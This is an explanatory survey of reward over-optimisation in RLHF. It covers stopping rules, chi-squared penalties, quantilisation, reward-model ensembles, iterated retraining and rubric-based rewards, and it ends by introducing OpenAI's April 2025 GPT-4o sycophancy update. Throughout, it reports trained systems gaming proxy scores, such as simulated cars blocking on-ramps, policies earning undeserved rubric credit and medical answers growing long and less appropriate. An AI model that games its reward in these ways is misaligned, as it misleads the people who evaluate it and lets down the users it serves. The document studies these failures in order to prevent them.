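Direct alignment algorithms don't use a separate reward model. They adjust the policy until it favours the replies that raters preferred over the ones they rejected more strongly than the reference policy does. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

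All three algorithms over-optimised, with the win rate rising and then falling as KL increased. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. Runs with weak penalties usually performed best after only a quarter of the data. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation and showed little or none with the largest model. Correcting for length didn't remove the problem, so the models were exploiting more than raters' preference for long answers.

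A likely cause is that comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose the reference policy gives the glowing letter (A), the letter with a calculation (B) and the refusal (C) each a third of the time. Raters split evenly between A and B, and nobody compares C with anything. A policy that gives A and B half the time each fits this data perfectly, but so does one that gives each of them 1% of the time and refuses the other 98%.

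Over-optimisation remains a problem in more recent work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models on best-of-n sampling with up to 405 samples, using a gold model in place of people. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model gave its picks higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model scored the Bradley-Terry picks lowest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that the outcome of best-of-n depends critically on how often replies get extreme reward scores (the tails of the distribution). Drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them is correct, but also that a wrong answer gets an exceptionally high score.

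### Why the true value turns down

In the earlier example, best-of-n sampling on h alone first raised the average true value of the three replies and then lowered it. A triangle with a corner for each reply shows why. Each point in the triangle is a policy for choosing among the replies. The average score is linear in the probabilities, so its uphill direction is the same everywhere in the triangle. Suppose the company optimises h alone, a reply's true value is again h + s, and the policy starts in the centre. Moving uphill on h takes probability from C and gives most of it to A and a little to B.

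| Policy | Average h | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C equally often | 0.62 | 1.32 |
| 60% A and 40% B | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Always A | 0.95 | 1.25 |

At 60% A and 40% B, the path reaches an edge of the triangle because the probability of C has fallen to zero. Raising h further requires moving along the edge towards A, which lowers the true value.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same thing happens in Markov decision processes. Each policy corresponds to a point that represents how often it takes each action in each situation, and the possible points form a many-sided solid. The optimisation path bends whenever it meets a new face, and any bend may turn it away from the direction of the true reward. This is more likely when the proxy and the true reward point in very different directions, and it becomes more likely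 as optimisation continues.

Their stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two directions. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain in the unobstructed uphill direction. In the example, the angle is 70°, so sin θ is 0.94. Along the edge, the gain is only 33% of what it was inside the triangle, so the company should stop when it reaches the edge. It should carry on to A only if it is confident that the angle is below about 19°.

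The rule is cautious because it protects against every true reward within the angle θ. If the true value were h + 0.3s, A would be the best reply, with a value of 1.04, and stopping at the edge would give only 1.00.

In about 30,000 tests in small simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. The stopping rule prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world. The rule gives no guarantee if the company underestimates θ.

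### Penalising unusual behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan observe in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that designers choose proxies that work for the behaviour they have in mind. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as optimising for the proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition is much less strict than unhackability, which is almost impossible when randomised policies are allowed.

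They prove a lower limit on the true reward, with gains in standard deviations under the reference policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the reference policy. For single replies it is

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

In the example, the correlation between h and h + s is 0.34. The mixture of 60% A and 40% B has a proxy gain of 0.75 and a χ² of 0.56, so the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.13. The actual gain is 0.25. Always giving A has a proxy gain of 1.07 and a χ² of 2, so the formula guarantees only that the true loss is at most 0.77. The actual loss is 0.51.

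The formula suggests penalising the square root of χ² instead of KL. χ² grows much faster than KL when training makes a rare reply more common. If the reference policy gives a strange reply once in a million times and training raises this to once in a hundred, that adds about 0.09 to KL but 100 to χ².

Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far a policy diverges from the reference policy in the situations it reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two measures are the same for a chatbot that writes single replies, but differ for assistants that use tools or hold long conversations.

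The table gives the true reward in four tests, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
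| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as for actions |
| χ² on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as for actions |

Having some penalty matters most. Without one, the autonomous cars in the traffic test learned to raise average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which left the cars behind them stuck. Including situations in the penalty made a large difference in the glucose test. The case for χ² over KL is weaker, because the gap is small for chat and a KL penalty on situations alone did best in the pandemic test, at −10.24. The researchers chose each penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a company with a vague goal can't do.

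### Preparing for the worst true reward

A company could also consider every true reward that has the assumed correlation with its proxy, and choose the policy whose worst case is best. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, do this with a method called Max-Min. They show that, in standard deviations, the worst possible true gain is

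r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

This subtracts the part of χ² that the proxy gain accounts for, so it doesn't penalise a policy for moving straight in the proxy's direction. For the resignation letter, it correctly gives a gain of 0.25 for the mixture and a loss of 0.51 for always giving A.

The next table compares Max-Min with ORPO, the method from *Correlated Proxies*. It adds a test in which a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler. Scores are relative to the reference policy, which scores zero.

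| Test | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chat | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min has the better worst case in all five tests, but that is what it optimises. Its actual true reward is lower in three of them. Some of the improvement also comes from estimating the divergence more carefully. When the researchers gave ORPO the same careful estimates, its worst case improved in all four tests where they tried it, and for tomatoes it was better than Max-Min's, at −1.09. (The tomato figures leave out situations that the reference policy never reached, which Max-Min visited least.)

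Choosing r is difficult. In the traffic test, the researchers trained Max-Min with eight assumed values of r from 0.1 to 0.8, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a higher true reward than the reference policy. They suggest starting with a moderate value when the correlation is unknown, but this advice is based on only a few simulated tests.

### Sampling from the top fraction

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler limit in 2016, called quantilisation. The system returns a random reply from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as the reference policy, instead of the reply with the highest score. To approximate this with q = 0.01, a company could draw 1,000 replies, rank them by score and pick one of the top 10 at random.

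No reply becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm rises by at most a factor of 1/q. If the reference policy seriously harms one user in 10,000, a system with q = 0.01 seriously harms at most one in 100. That worst case happens only if all the harmful replies are in the top 1%. If high-scoring replies are no more harmful than others, the rate stays at one in 10,000.

This limit holds for every reasonable definition of harm at once, so it suits a vague goal well and nobody has to define harm first. Best-of-n has a similar limit, with n in place of 1/q, because it can only select a reply that appears among the n draws.

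But this limit on expected harm is only useful if the reference policy is already safe and q isn't tiny. If one user in 100 is harmed, that is 10,000 people in a million. The 1/q factors also multiply if the system quantilises each reply separately. With q = 0.1, expected harm over a three-reply conversation could rise by a factor of 1,000, so the company should rank whole conversations instead. Quantilisation also can't find a good reply that the reference policy almost never produces.

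### When a KL penalty isn't enough

Suppose a reply's score is its true value plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves with the same spread, a reply that scores 4 above average has an expected true value 2 above average. On average, half of any gain in score from selection is error, but the true value keeps rising with the score.

This can fail if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so one reply in 100 million has an error above 10,000. A policy could give such replies 1% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference policy. Its average score would rise by at least about 100, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only about 0.13. The true value would hardly change, since 99% of the replies would be unaffected.

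If the errors have a light tail, moving a small probability onto very large errors produces a large KL divergence. For example, if the chance of an error above t is exp(−t), putting 1% of the probability on errors above 10,000 gives a KL divergence of about 100. The KL penalty then grows along with the false gain in the score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the error in a reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with no more true value than the reference policy, even under a KL penalty. When the error is light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true value. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward might not be.

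A χ² penalty is stronger here. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² is about 10,000, and its square root, 100, is about as large as the false gain. A company can also bound the scores. Errors can't have a heavy tail if every score lies between 0 and 1, as h and s do. Bounded scores can still be misleading, since optimising h alone leads to the glowing letter.

### Treating the stated score as evidence

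The methods so far limit how hard a system optimises the score. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other researchers proposed in 2017, changes how the system interprets it. The designer chose the score because it produced good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. The system therefore treats her choice as evidence about her real goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(true goal | stated score) ∝ P(stated score | true goal) × P(true goal)

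Given a particular true goal, a designer is likely to choose the stated score if optimising it in her test situations would serve that goal well. In the original example, a designer tests a robot on ground without lava, so her reward provides no useful information about lava. The robot remains uncertain whether lava is bad and, if it is cautious, goes round it.

Suppose the company tested its assistant on recipes and routine emails, where the replies that users liked best were also the safest. It was then equally likely to choose approval as the score whether its real goal was helpfulness or safety. If the two goals were equally likely before considering that choice, they still are. The resignation letter is the first message for which the two goals favour different replies. The system chooses B whether it averages over the two goals or judges each reply by the goal it serves worse.

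These two options are the equally weighted sum and the minimum again, so the company still needs an aggregation rule and comparable scales. It also has to list the possible goals in advance. If safety isn't on the list, evidence can't add it. But the system can recognise when the possible goals conflict and ask a person before it acts.

### Choosing a stopping point without a gold score

A company with a vague goal has no gold score, and training statistics are a poor substitute. The proxy score usually keeps rising after quality has started to fall. Rafailov and colleagues found that, for direct alignment algorithms, neither training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs reliably predicted how good the model's summaries were.

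The most direct method is to save copies of the model during training and have people compare their replies. The copies should be evenly spaced in d and include early ones, since quality can peak after a quarter of the data. Judges should again be free to answer "I can't say". Distinguishing a 55% win rate from 50% at two standard errors takes about 400 comparisons, while distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 2,500.

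A curve fitted to ratings of a few early copies can predict the peak, but a small error in the ratings can move the prediction a long way. Suppose people's ratings, on a suitable scale, show gains of 0.92 at d = 2 and 1.29 at d = 4. These imply α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, with a peak at a KL of 55. If the second gain were 1.20 instead, the predicted peak would be at a KL of about 28. The curve is therefore more useful for deciding which copy to test next than for deciding where to stop.

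Another method needs people to rate only replies from the reference policy. The company correlates their ratings with its score to estimate r, then tracks the proxy gain and χ² during training. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the true reward must have improved if their lower limit is above zero. For the limit to be above zero, the proxy gain must exceed 0.94 × √χ² when r = 0.34, but only 0.6 × √χ² when r = 0.8. However, χ² is hard to estimate for a language model because a few rare replies can dominate it.

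For best-of-n, the company can use the samples' scores to decide when to stop sampling. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes an early-stopping method that fits a mixture of bell curves to the scores so far. The method was designed for problems with checkable answers, so a company would have to test it separately on advice that might harm someone.

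If several copies look equally good, the company should choose the earliest. On the fitted curves, stopping at half the best distance loses only 15% to 25% of the gain, while going too far can eventually lose all of it. Harm to users takes longer to appear than approval, which is another reason to stop early. Choosing the best of many copies is a mild form of optimisation, so the company should measure the chosen copy again with new prompts and judges.

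## Whether the combinations hold when the scores are learned

The worked examples so far mostly treated a reply's helpfulness score h and safety score s as correct. In practice, a learned grader produces each score, so the total reflects the grader's errors as well as the reply's real qualities.

### How selection favours the noisier score

Suppose true helpfulness and true safety each have a variance of 1 across replies. The helpfulness grader's error has a variance of 0.25, and the safety grader's error has a variance of 4, because harm is harder to judge. All four quantities are independent and follow bell curves. The summed score then has a variance of 6.25 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The company picks a reply whose summed score is 6.25 above average, a level that only about one reply in 160 reaches.

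Under these assumptions, each quantity's expected share of the gain equals its share of the variance.

| Quantity | Variance | Expected rise |
|---|---|---|
| True helpfulness | 1 | 1.00 |
| Error in the helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| True safety | 1 | 1.00 |
| Error in the safety score | 4 | 4.00 |

The safety score has risen by 5 and the helpfulness score by 1.25, but the real improvement in each is 1. Someone who looked only at the scores would think the company had picked this reply mainly for its safety.

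This happens even if nothing in the system is trying to fool the safety grader. An unusually high total usually comes from whatever varies most, which here is the safety grader's error. The vague goal usually has the noisiest grader. GPT-4o, for example, was much less accurate on the "leaky" medical replies described earlier than on clearly safe or unsafe ones. Part of the variance of 4 may also come from arbitrary decisions about borderline cases.

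### What other rules do with the errors

In this example, a reply's expected true safety is one fifth of its safety score, because true safety accounts for 1 of the score's 5 units of variance. Its expected true helpfulness is four fifths of its helpfulness score. A rule that uses only the two scores can change how far each score rises, but not these fractions.

The table compares four rules at the same level of selection, about one reply in 160. All values are relative to the average reply.

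| Rule | Helpfulness score | True helpfulness | Safety score | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.25 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Minimum | 2.15 | 1.72 | 2.95 | 0.59 |
| Safety score of at least 2.24, then highest helpfulness | 1.97 | 1.58 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 × helpfulness + 0.2 × safety | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Taking the minimum reduces the false part of the rise in safety from 4.00 to 2.36, because raising the safety score above the helpfulness score doesn't raise the minimum. But it also reduces the real part from 1.00 to 0.59. The last rule, which weights each score by its grader's reliability, gives the highest total true value (2.50, compared with 2.00 for the plain sum) but the lowest true safety. A company that lowers the weight of its safety score because it trusts that score less therefore gets a more helpful but less safe assistant, which may be the opposite of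 what it wanted.

The effect of maximising the product depends on whether the bell curves describe the scores or their logarithms. If they describe the logarithms, maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, and most of the gain again comes from the noisier score.

A threshold works worst when more helpful replies tend to be less safe, because the most helpful replies that pass then tend to score just above the threshold. Replies with a safety score of exactly 2.24 have an average true safety of only 0.45, and 31% of them are less safe than the average reply.

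Limiting compensation helps only when an unsafe reply gets a low safety score, so none of these rules helps if the grader badly overrates one. Suppose training produces a wording of the glowing letter (A) that raises its safety score from 0.30 to 0.90 without making it safer. A now scores higher than the letter with a calculation (B) on the sum, the product (0.855 against 0.56) and the minimum (0.90 against 0.70), and it passes any threshold up to 0.90.

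### Why a low test error isn't enough

The calculation is optimistic in keeping the graders' errors the same size however hard the company selects. A company normally measures a grader's error on ordinary replies, but training then moves the policy towards unusual ones.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study reward models that have a low error on the available data but still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but also that, for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret.

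An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the reference policy gives a reply, Z, once in 10,000 replies. Z is worth 0, but the reward model scores it at 1. The model scores every other reply correctly, and the best of them is worth 0.80. The average error on the reference policy's replies is only 0.0001, which would look excellent in testing. But a policy that maximises the score always gives Z, so its regret is 0.80.

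Z wins only if the model overrates it by more than 0.80, which adds at least 0.00008 to the average error. An average error below 0.00008 would therefore have ruled this failure out. If the reference policy gave Z once in a million replies, the limit would be a hundred times lower. A company can't tell what average error is low enough without knowing how rarely its data includes the replies that training might find.

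Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the best reply half the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.01, the trained policy still almost always gives Z. With β = 0.1, it gives Z less than once in 600 times. A penalty can prevent the failure, but how strong it must be depends on how rare and how overrated the worst reply is, and the company knows neither.

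With several reward models, the company has to worry about this problem in each one. It is hardest to rule out for the vague goal, because someone has to decide how to label the borderline replies used for testing.

### Holding each score within its useful range

One response is to stop raising a score once it no longer tracks the real goal. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls the value at which a score stops tracking the goal its "proxy point".

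They trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score, METEOR, compared the wording of the model's line with the real line's. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, the researchers averaged several other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity.

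When they trained on either score alone, without a KL penalty, measured quality rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to the results to predict quality from both scores together, and it peaked at a different pair of values from the two proxy points they had found separately. They attribute this to the scores being correlated, so that training on one also moves the other. A company therefore can't find the best stopping values for safety and helpfulness in separate runs and then combine them.

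The researchers used the joint proxy points as constraints. In the section on constraints, a threshold was a floor for safety. Here it can also be a ceiling or an exact target. They compared several versions with ordinary training on a weighted sum:

- **Exact target:** stay as close as possible to the reference policy while holding each score at its proxy point.
- **Floor:** stay as close as possible to the reference policy while keeping each score at or above its proxy point.
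- **Ceiling:** maximise the weighted sum while keeping each score at or below its proxy point and limiting the KL divergence.

As in other Lagrangian methods, the weights changed during training. With an exact target, a score's weight can become negative, so training lowers the score if it rises past its proxy point.

The exact target and the floor both did better than the weighted sum. The exact target finished slightly ahead of the floor, possibly because the floor let the intent score keep rising past its proxy point. The ceiling did less well, probably because training was unstable. When the researchers trained for three times as long, the exact target held up better than the weighted sum, whose weights they had tuned for the shorter run.

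Targets set 10% too high led to over-optimisation, while targets set 10% too low gave faster progress at first but a lower final result. Proxy points found jointly worked better than points found separately.

This is evidence that constraints can control over-optimisation with two scores, but the test was easy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which adapted the method to a single learned reward model, describes the original scores as rule-based. Neither measured anything like harm. Moskovitz and colleagues also concede that all their methods need some access to the true goal, and for a vague goal each check against it means asking people. They used ten training runs to find the proxy points, then tried a search that adjusts the targets during only a single run. The search performed well, though it sometimes settled on a local peak,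 and it may have started near a good target because the workable range was small.

### Using several graders for one goal

A company can also try to reduce the errors themselves. If five safety graders each make independent errors with a variance of 4, the error in their average has a variance of only 0.8. The real share of a rise in the safety score then goes up from 20% to 56%. But if 3 of the 4 units of variance come from errors that all five graders share, averaging leaves an error variance of 3.2, and the real share is only 24%.

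Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining a group of reward models, known as an ensemble, that all score the same goal:

- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
- **Variance penalty:** the average minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose four graders give reply A a safety score of 0.25 and a fifth gives it 0.95. The mean is 0.39 and the worst case is 0.25. Subtracting the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 reduces the mean to 0.35. The effect of this penalty depends on the scale, because variance is in squared units. On a scale from 0 to 10, the mean would be 3.9 and the penalty 3.92, so the penalty would remove the whole score instead of a tenth of it.

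The researchers followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against them. In some tests they also made 25% of the preference labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters.

With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 samples, the worst case and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three beat the average result of a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

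Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the worst case and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of β = 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which made the final model considerably worse.

Wrong labels of this kind simulate noise, but not a bias that most raters share. The gold model can't reveal such a bias, because it provides both the labels and the final evaluation.

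In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much the members of an ensemble have in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size scored almost equally well on ordinary test data. On the Reddit summarisation task, for example, the smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

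When two similarly accurate reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same outputs. The reward models also disagreed more as training moved the policy away from where it had started.

Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Coste and colleagues used the second kind, which takes less compute because its members share one pretrained model. But even the members of the more varied ensembles shared weaknesses, which training exploited. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long,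 and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

The worst-case rule worked well for Coste and colleagues, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum did worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. The minimum can be misleading because preference data doesn't fix a reward model's zero point, which can differ from one message to the next. If one grader's scores are all 3 points lower than the others' for a certain message, the minimum is that grader's score. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

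When a goal is vague, graders will often disagree about borderline replies, so penalising disagreement also steers the policy away from those replies. For safety, this is the cautious choice, similar to accepting only replies that are safe under every definition. For helpfulness, it may just penalise unusual answers.

### Retraining the graders as the policy changes

Instead of adding reward models, a company can collect new comparisons of the latest policy's replies, retrain its reward model and optimise again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds, again with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million.

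Retraining helped a great deal. Strong optimisation pushed the gold score below zero after one round, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even far from the reference policy, provided each round restarted from that policy. The gains shrank after the third round for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The researchers also compared ways of reusing earlier work. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Averaging either the scores or the parameters of the reward models from every round did no better than using only the latest model. But with larger reward models, using the average or worst-case score across rounds came close to pooling the data. Merging may therefore be more useful with modern graders, which are far larger than any in this study.

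Restarting from the reference policy in every round was safest. A policy carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with an updated reward model. If a company finds that its assistant has learned to game the safety score, it should therefore go back to an earlier copy, because correcting the score may not be enough.

### Rubrics with many criteria

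Many companies and researchers now score open-ended answers with a rubric, a checklist written for each message. A grader model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. For the resignation letter, the criteria might be that the reply mentions an emergency fund, health insurance, notice periods and tax, and works out how long the user's savings would last. Like OpenAI's rule-based rewards, a rubric splits a vague goal into many narrow questions, but a high score on some can then offset a low score on others.

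*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the damage in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics and scored them on two measures. "Coverage" is the share of points earned on detailed criteria like those used in training. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or lost in a long answer. A language model not used in training graded both.

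| 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by more than five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

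The researchers found the cause in the reward before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore drop the key advice, name one more item and still get a much higher reward.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has three criteria of equal weight, and the model meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time. Under a sum, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points increases the expected reward by the same amount. With all-or-nothing credit and independent criteria, the expected credit is proportional to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2,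 so improving the hard criterion by 10 points increases it 4.5 times as much as improving an easy one. This is the product rule applied within each group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit, for example if the answer delays urgent care.

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. Since shorter answers and different weights recovered almost nothing, this is good evidence that summing the criterion scores caused part of the loss. It is weaker evidence for strict all-or-nothing rules, because partial credit for each group worked about as well, as did asking the grader for one overall score. The researchers don't claim that strict grouping is the best option. The better methods all avoid scoring each criterion alone and adding up the results.

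Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so a longer answer can earn more, and training with it produced replies about three times as long as the untrained model's. Training the model to imitate the dataset's example answers produced an appropriateness score of 66.3 with about the same coverage. A company with good example answers might therefore do better in this domain by imitating them than by optimising a rubric, though imitation lowered scores on a difficult science test.

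The results also varied by subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

### Wrong grades and missing criteria

A policy can score too high on a rubric because the grader makes mistakes or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes. At Scale AI, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science rubrics, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then checked the grades.

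At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had just begun to credit and counted how many of these credits all three checkers rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

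By the end of training with the weak grader, the model was mostly learning to earn undeserved credit. These figures are probably low, since they count only cases that all three checkers rejected. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while its training reward was still rising.

The two graders made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. The most common, at 33% of cases, was to mark a criterion with several parts as met when the answer met only some of them. ProRubric may be prone to this mistake, because its grader gives a single verdict on each group of criteria and so has to notice any missing part. A company could instead ask the grader about each criterion separately and have a program combine the answers, though that requires more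 questions.

A better grader didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare the untrained model with the medical model trained by the strong grader. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of messages when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

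The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. It is fairly easy to list the facts a good answer includes, but very hard to list all the ways an answer can mislead someone. "Do not harm the person you advise" is a goal about what to avoid, so a rubric for it is likely to have the same gap.

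Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the criteria. Their results are compatible. Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered at most about 38% of the loss in medicine, so missing criteria could explain much of the rest. However, the evidence for missing criteria is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing the explanation by adding criteria about what to avoid. Both studies use language models as final judges. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges disagreed about whether the ProRubric model was better than the untrained one.

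*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a different remedy: leaving out a random selection of criteria at every training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. All the replies to a message are still scored on the same shortened list, so the comparison between them is fair. If the criteria have equal weights, though, the expected reward is the same as for the full list, so on average a reply can still make up for failing an important criterion by meeting an easy one.

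Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign of trouble that requires no outside grader. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write those answers without the rubric. A shrinking gap means the model has learned the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the three checkers scored the model highest. With the weak grader, the training reward gave no such signal.

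### Larger models and better graders

Most of these experiments used models much smaller than commercial assistants, but a larger policy alone doesn't seem to reduce the problems. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical test with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Better graders help. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The way of combining criteria still mattered with a larger policy of 8 billion parameters, where appropriateness was 29.5 for the weighted sum and 45.8 for ProRubric.

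Results from commercial systems are mixed. Human reviewers preferred the replies that OpenAI's safe-completions produced, while a weighted sum that included predicted Love reactions made Meta's chatbot less helpful. OpenAI graded safety against a detailed written policy and Meta predicted a rare user reaction, so the difference in results doesn't show that multiplying scores works better than adding them. Companies have stronger evidence for improving the grader of their vague goal than for using any particular formula, although a plain sum of many small criteria is a poor default.

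## Checking the trained system

A company can train a model that fails on a goal the company never measured properly, even with a sensible rule for combining scores and a cautious stopping point. OpenAI released such a model in April 2025, after it had done well in the company's own tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, covering whether replies are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. For the update that the account describes, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and fresh data.

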